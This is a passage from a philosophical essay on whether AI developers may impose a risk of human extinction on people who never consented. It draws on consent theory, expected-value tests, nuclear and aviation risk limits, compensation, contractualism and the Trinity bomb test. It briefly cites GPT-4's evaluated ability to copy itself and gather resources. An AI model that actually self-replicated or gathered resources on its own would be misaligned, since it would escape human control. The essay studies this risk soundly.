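- Hypothetical consent means working out what people would agree to under suitable conditions. It is the easiest to apply, but nobody has actually agreed to anything, and people with different ideas of a good society may reject the conditions themselves.

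Wong does not conclude that geoengineering must be illegitimate. The kind of consent someone demands depends on the kind of democracy they favour, and a supporter of representative government may settle for less than someone who wants everybody to take part in the decision. Explicit consent to frontier AI faces all the obstacles Wong lists. Implied consent is no easier to establish, because people would have to already accept another technology with a comparable chance of killing everyone. The closest example is the world's nuclear arsenals, which most people never agreed to either.

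Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that other considerations can override the objection that states and citizens have not consented to solar geoengineering. They are writing about a worsening climate crisis in which governments act too slowly. The argument is weaker for an AI company, because the company helps create the danger it needs to justify. It would have to show that its models protect people from something worse.

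### Expected benefit

Under one test, a risk is permissible if the expected benefits to everyone exceed the expected harm. Häggström considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The model could still pass this test if it saved more than 8,000 lives.

We can state the case for haste in the same terms. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually postpone half of those deaths by decades, 30 million people lose those decades for each year of delay. But each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.4 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, so people who accept this test can sincerely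 disagree about delay.

Scott Aaronson defends his 2% limit on related grounds, arguing that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. Suppose those other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and AI would remove them all. Waiting ten years for AI would then lower humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point. If the wait reduced the risk from AI by more than that, waiting would be the better choice. Aaronson's reasoning therefore supports building advanced AI at some point much more than it supports building it quickly.

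If each new model were allowed a 2% risk of causing extinction, extinction could become more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk over those releases below 2%, each model's risk would have to stay below about 1 in 1,700.

Hansson doubts that expected values are a good guide to such rare events. If a seat-belt law lowers expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people really will die each year, because chance evens out over thousands of accidents. Extinction can happen at most once, so chance cannot even out. Häggström is also uneasy about multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If he counted the 10 quadrillion people who might live on Earth in the future, the one-in-a-million risk would mean a loss of 10 billion expected lives. Some estimates of the future population are so large that even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected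 deaths. It would then be wrong even to cross the street, which is the paralysis problem again.

Counting future beings can also favour recklessness. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, warns that people who want to maximize total wellbeing might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of blissful AIs. It cites one researcher's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction for roughly this reason, though it concedes that the people it names may not endorse extinction. But the test does support accepting the risk if someone assumes there will be that many blissful AIs.

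The test also leaves out who bears the harm. In Hansson's example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, so by this test he should be sent in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, and few people would force him in against his will.

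### What regulators allow in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in some industries have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the limits for American aircraft and British nuclear plants. For comparison with Aaronson's 2%, the table also shows how long a risk at each limit would take to add up to 2%.

| Limit | Probability | Time to reach 2% |
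| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | About 2,300 years of non-stop flying |
| UK nuclear plant: risk of death "unacceptable" above this | 1 in 10,000 per year | About 200 years |
| UK nuclear plant: risk of death "broadly acceptable" below this | 1 in 1 million per year | About 20,000 years |

The British regulator's targets are ten times stricter for accidents that could kill 100 people or more, but it has no target for accidents that could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade averages at least 1% a year. Even a tenth of that would be ten times the level that Britain considers unacceptable for a nuclear plant.

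Frontier AI companies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. For example, a company might tighten security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Outsiders can learn from a crossed threshold that a harm has become possible, but not how likely it is or how many people it would kill. Its likelihood and death toll depend on circumstances outside the model, such as who wants such a weapon and what other obstacles they face.

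Many companies also judge *marginal* risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, after 25 such increases the risk is almost 11 times as high as at the start, even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out a safety margin for mistakes in their own testing, and rarely explain in their frameworks how to judge several risks together.

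In American aviation, the regulator, not the company, decides how often a catastrophic failure is acceptable. Engineers also have decades of data on how aircraft parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so a developer that adopted aviation's limit would not know whether its next model met it.

### Paying the people at risk

Compensation could partly replace consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick held that people may sometimes cross someone's boundaries without asking if they compensate that person. A driver can't negotiate with every pedestrian in advance, so it makes sense to let drivers use the road if they can pay for the injuries they cause.

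Nozick gave two reasons for limiting this. If anyone could break your arm for a fixed price, you would live in fear of it even if you were sure of being paid. Payment that only covers the loss also leaves all the profit with the person who caused it, whereas someone whose consent was needed could have bargained for a share. Both reasons apply to AI. Many people already fear a catastrophe, and a public that could refuse the risk could have asked for a large part of the gains.

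Companies could pay for some accidents, up to the limit of their assets and insurance. Extinction would leave nobody to pay, so any compensation would have to be paid in advance. At $10 million per life, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be $10 per person, or $82 billion worldwide. That is slightly less than Anthropic raised in its share offering. At the same rate, compensation for a 2% risk would be $1,640 trillion, or about 14 years of world output.

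So a company could conceivably pay in advance for a very small risk of extinction, but not for the one that Aaronson would accept. Even with the $10 payment, the company would set the price and the recipient couldn't refuse it.

Nozick also asked what society owes people it forbids to take risks. He argued that if it stops an epileptic from driving, it should compensate him, perhaps by helping with taxi fares, because driving is an ordinary activity and losing it puts him at a disadvantage. Nozick meant this principle to exclude people who play Russian roulette on others and manufacturers who use an unusual and dangerous process. Training a frontier model looks much more like the dangerous process than like driving to work, so a government that stopped it would probably owe the company nothing under Nozick's principle.

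### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson looks for a rule that permits traffic but does not let some people profit by endangering others. He first considers allowing a risk only if the exposed person gains more from it than they lose. That is too strict, because it would forbid a stranger's drive across my city, from which I gain nothing. But I do gain from a system that lets us both drive near each other. People can also exchange different risks. You might live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone far away lives beside a factory that makes something you need.

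Such a system could still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while an upper class lives in safety and comfort. His final rule therefore permits a risk only if it is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to ...", where "her" means each person exposed.

A farmer in Malawi who expects to live another 40 years would lose 0.8 of a year on average from a 2% chance of extinction. If success would bring medicines that add three years to the farmer's life, a 98% chance of success gives an average gain of 2.9 years, and the farmer gains on balance. If the medicines are expensive and the farmer can expect only six more months from them, the average gain is about 0.5 of a year, and the farmer loses on balance. Hansson's rule then forbids the risk, however much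 people in richer countries would benefit.

Companies and governments have some control over which of these happens. They could pay for medicines to reach Malawi, and they could make the promise binding before building the models. Fairness is harder to arrange, because an AI company's founder would get billions of dollars in addition to the same three years, while facing the same 2% risk as the farmer. Drivers also expose each other to similar risks, but the farmer does nothing that puts the founder in comparable danger.

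Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it doesn't specify how equal the gains must be. It still fits ordinary judgments better than its rivals do. It explains why most people accept the risks of traffic, it prevents a large total benefit from outweighing the harm to individuals, and a developer could take concrete steps to satisfy it. Frontier AI companies don't satisfy it today, because nothing guarantees that the people with least to gain will benefit on balance.

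### What each person could reasonably reject

Under the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is permissible if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with a proposal to kill one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. The ten million can't add their discomforts together, so Bob's objection is far stronger than any of theirs.

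Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's objections to a risk before or after its outcome. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. Contractualists who judge *ex ante*, or beforehand, compare that small chance with what passengers would lose if nobody could fly, and permit air travel. Those who judge *ex post*, or by outcome, point out that about ten people will be badly hurt. Each of those ten will have a stronger objection than someone who misses a holiday, so air travel seems wrong.

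*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) reports that Scanlon first judged risks by their outcomes but later came to judge them beforehand. A case from the philosopher Johann Frick supports the change. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. Every child has reason beforehand to prefer the second vaccine, but judged by outcome, the children who die have the strongest objection to it.

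Judging risks beforehand also has unpleasant results. Suikkanen describes a field with one buried mine and 100 labourers about to start work. You could remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury the mine would cause. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of that injury, so each one's objection is a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there even though one of them will be maimed. Scanlon's early worry was about a rule that forces a few randomly chosen people into dangerous medical experiments, since everyone might expect to benefit from it before the names are drawn.

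Both versions of contractualism give the wrong answer when applied to extinction. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of killing everyone but would raise one dying patient's chance of survival by 45 percentage points. Judged beforehand, the patient's objection to banning the model is stronger than any healthy person's objection to a 2% risk of death. Because contractualists compare objections one person at a time, the patient's would prevail against those of all 8.2 billion people, even though the expected death toll is 164 million.

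Judging by outcome is also too lenient because it might discount a small risk of killing everyone. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. If 8 billion people each had a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 deaths would be foreseeable. A single event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion has the same expected deaths, but probably nobody would die. People who judge by outcome might therefore discount it, although most of us would think it worse. They would reach a different answer if they considered a whole series of models, because after 150 separate 2% risks the chance of extinction is 95%, which is certainly foreseeable.

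In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that many contractualist principles amount to adding up harms and benefits, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risks. The extinction cases give her some support. Suikkanen tries to defend the outcome view by also counting the risks people live under, but the burden of a 2% risk on a healthy person is still smaller than the patient's loss.

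The philosopher Rahul Kumar offers a more promising reply. As Endörfer reports, Kumar thinks people can object to permitting a certain kind of conduct, independently of its consequences. Someone could object to letting private companies decide how large a chance of death everybody else will face. The dying patient needs the medicine but doesn't particularly need a private company to make that decision. On this reading, contractualism could allow AI development under public control but gives much less support to the present arrangement.

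Kumar would permit air travel only if airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Endörfer doubts that judging a risk before its outcome is known can justify full compensation. If an injured farmer's arm is worth $500,000, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it was worth only 50 cents, and offering him that seems callous. Contractualists who judge by outcome can say he is owed something for the arm itself.

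### The Trinity test

Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely, and three physicists studied the matter more closely. Their calculations supported that view, but they ended their report, which Häggström quotes, by writing that the complexity of the argument "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The project tested the bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

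The report is dated 1946, so nobody read that sentence before the test, but it shows that some doubt remained. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that they would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that limit amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, close to Häggström's figure for a one-in-a-million risk today. The physicist Hans Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability.

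Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". In both cases the people in charge went ahead and nothing terrible happened. That doesn't prove they were right to proceed, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't prove it was safe.

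The comparison is too favorable to AI developers in one respect, because nobody has a theory that could settle in advance what a superintelligent system would do. The physicists were asking about reactions that obeyed known laws, and better calculations have since shown that ignition was impossible.

The test did harm people. Fallout drifted over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning. In 2025, 80 years after the test, Congress extended its compensation scheme for radiation victims to people who had lived downwind. By then, most people who had been adults in 1945 were dead.

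### The developers' defence

AI developers give two main reasons for going ahead. The first is the size of the benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which he called "the compressed 21st century". If he is right, many people would die because of a delay of a few years, and any fair test must take them into account.

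The other reason is that rivals would proceed anyway. Sam Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders.

Any single company may well be right that stopping alone would achieve very little. Suppose five developers each contribute two percentage points to a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one stops and its rivals take over 90% of its work, which remains just as dangerous, the total falls only to 9.8%. But if all five stopped, the whole 10% would disappear. The small effect of one company stopping therefore cannot justify the risk that all five impose together.

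It does give each of them a reason to seek an agreement that binds everyone. A developer that sincerely regrets the race should welcome a rule to end it, and one that lobbied against such a rule could no longer blame its rivals. Amodei's public call for a slower pace is consistent with sincere regret. Häggström also doubts the common argument that China would carry on regardless, since Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world.

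The leading companies have partly created the rivals they point to. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders shared that ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about, and if each believes it is the safest, at most one of them is right.

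The Manhattan Project began as a race too, because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, and the test took place two months after Germany surrendered. People who take a risk only because of a rival should be ready to stop when the rival does, though stopping is harder than promising to stop.

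The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who can take a job developing biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who cares only about results would tell George to accept, but Williams thought the choice was harder than that, because George is responsible for what he himself does as well as for what happens. A safety-minded developer can use the argument for accepting to justify joining the AI race, and the argument might be correct if the developer really does lower the total danger. But the people it endangers could fairly ask for evidence that it does, judged by someone other than the developer.

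### What makes missing consent matter more

A driver and a frontier AI developer both endanger people who never agreed to the risk, but the driver can offer those people much more in place of their consent.

People can learn from car crashes. Decades of accidents led to seat belts, better brakes and safer roads, and airliners became safe in much the same way. This is partly why it is reasonable to let people drive before anyone knows exactly how dangerous driving is. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, so a developer would need strong evidence of safety before taking the risk. The size of the loss matters for a similar reason. A town that loses ten people still has families, doctors and courts to look after the survivors, but a catastrophe that killed billions could destroy the institutions that help people recover.

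The freedom to leave can also partly substitute for consent. Someone who hates living near a nuclear plant can move, if they can afford to, and those who stay have had at least some choice. No one can move away from a global catastrophe, so a developer cannot treat people's staying put as even partial consent.

Most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it. Frontier AI may benefit everyone, but founders and investors stand to gain far more than a farmer in Malawi, and they are the ones choosing to proceed. Someone who takes most of the profit from a risk needs a better justification for imposing it than someone who shares the gains equally. Compensating victims could reduce this inequality after a smaller accident, but extinction would leave no one to compensate.

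Not every danger from AI has all these features. If a model helped criminals carry out a $5 trillion cyberattack, people would survive to repair the damage, change the rules and demand compensation. With enough insurance, strict public oversight and a fair division of the gains, a company might be able to justify the risk of such an attack to people who never agreed to it.
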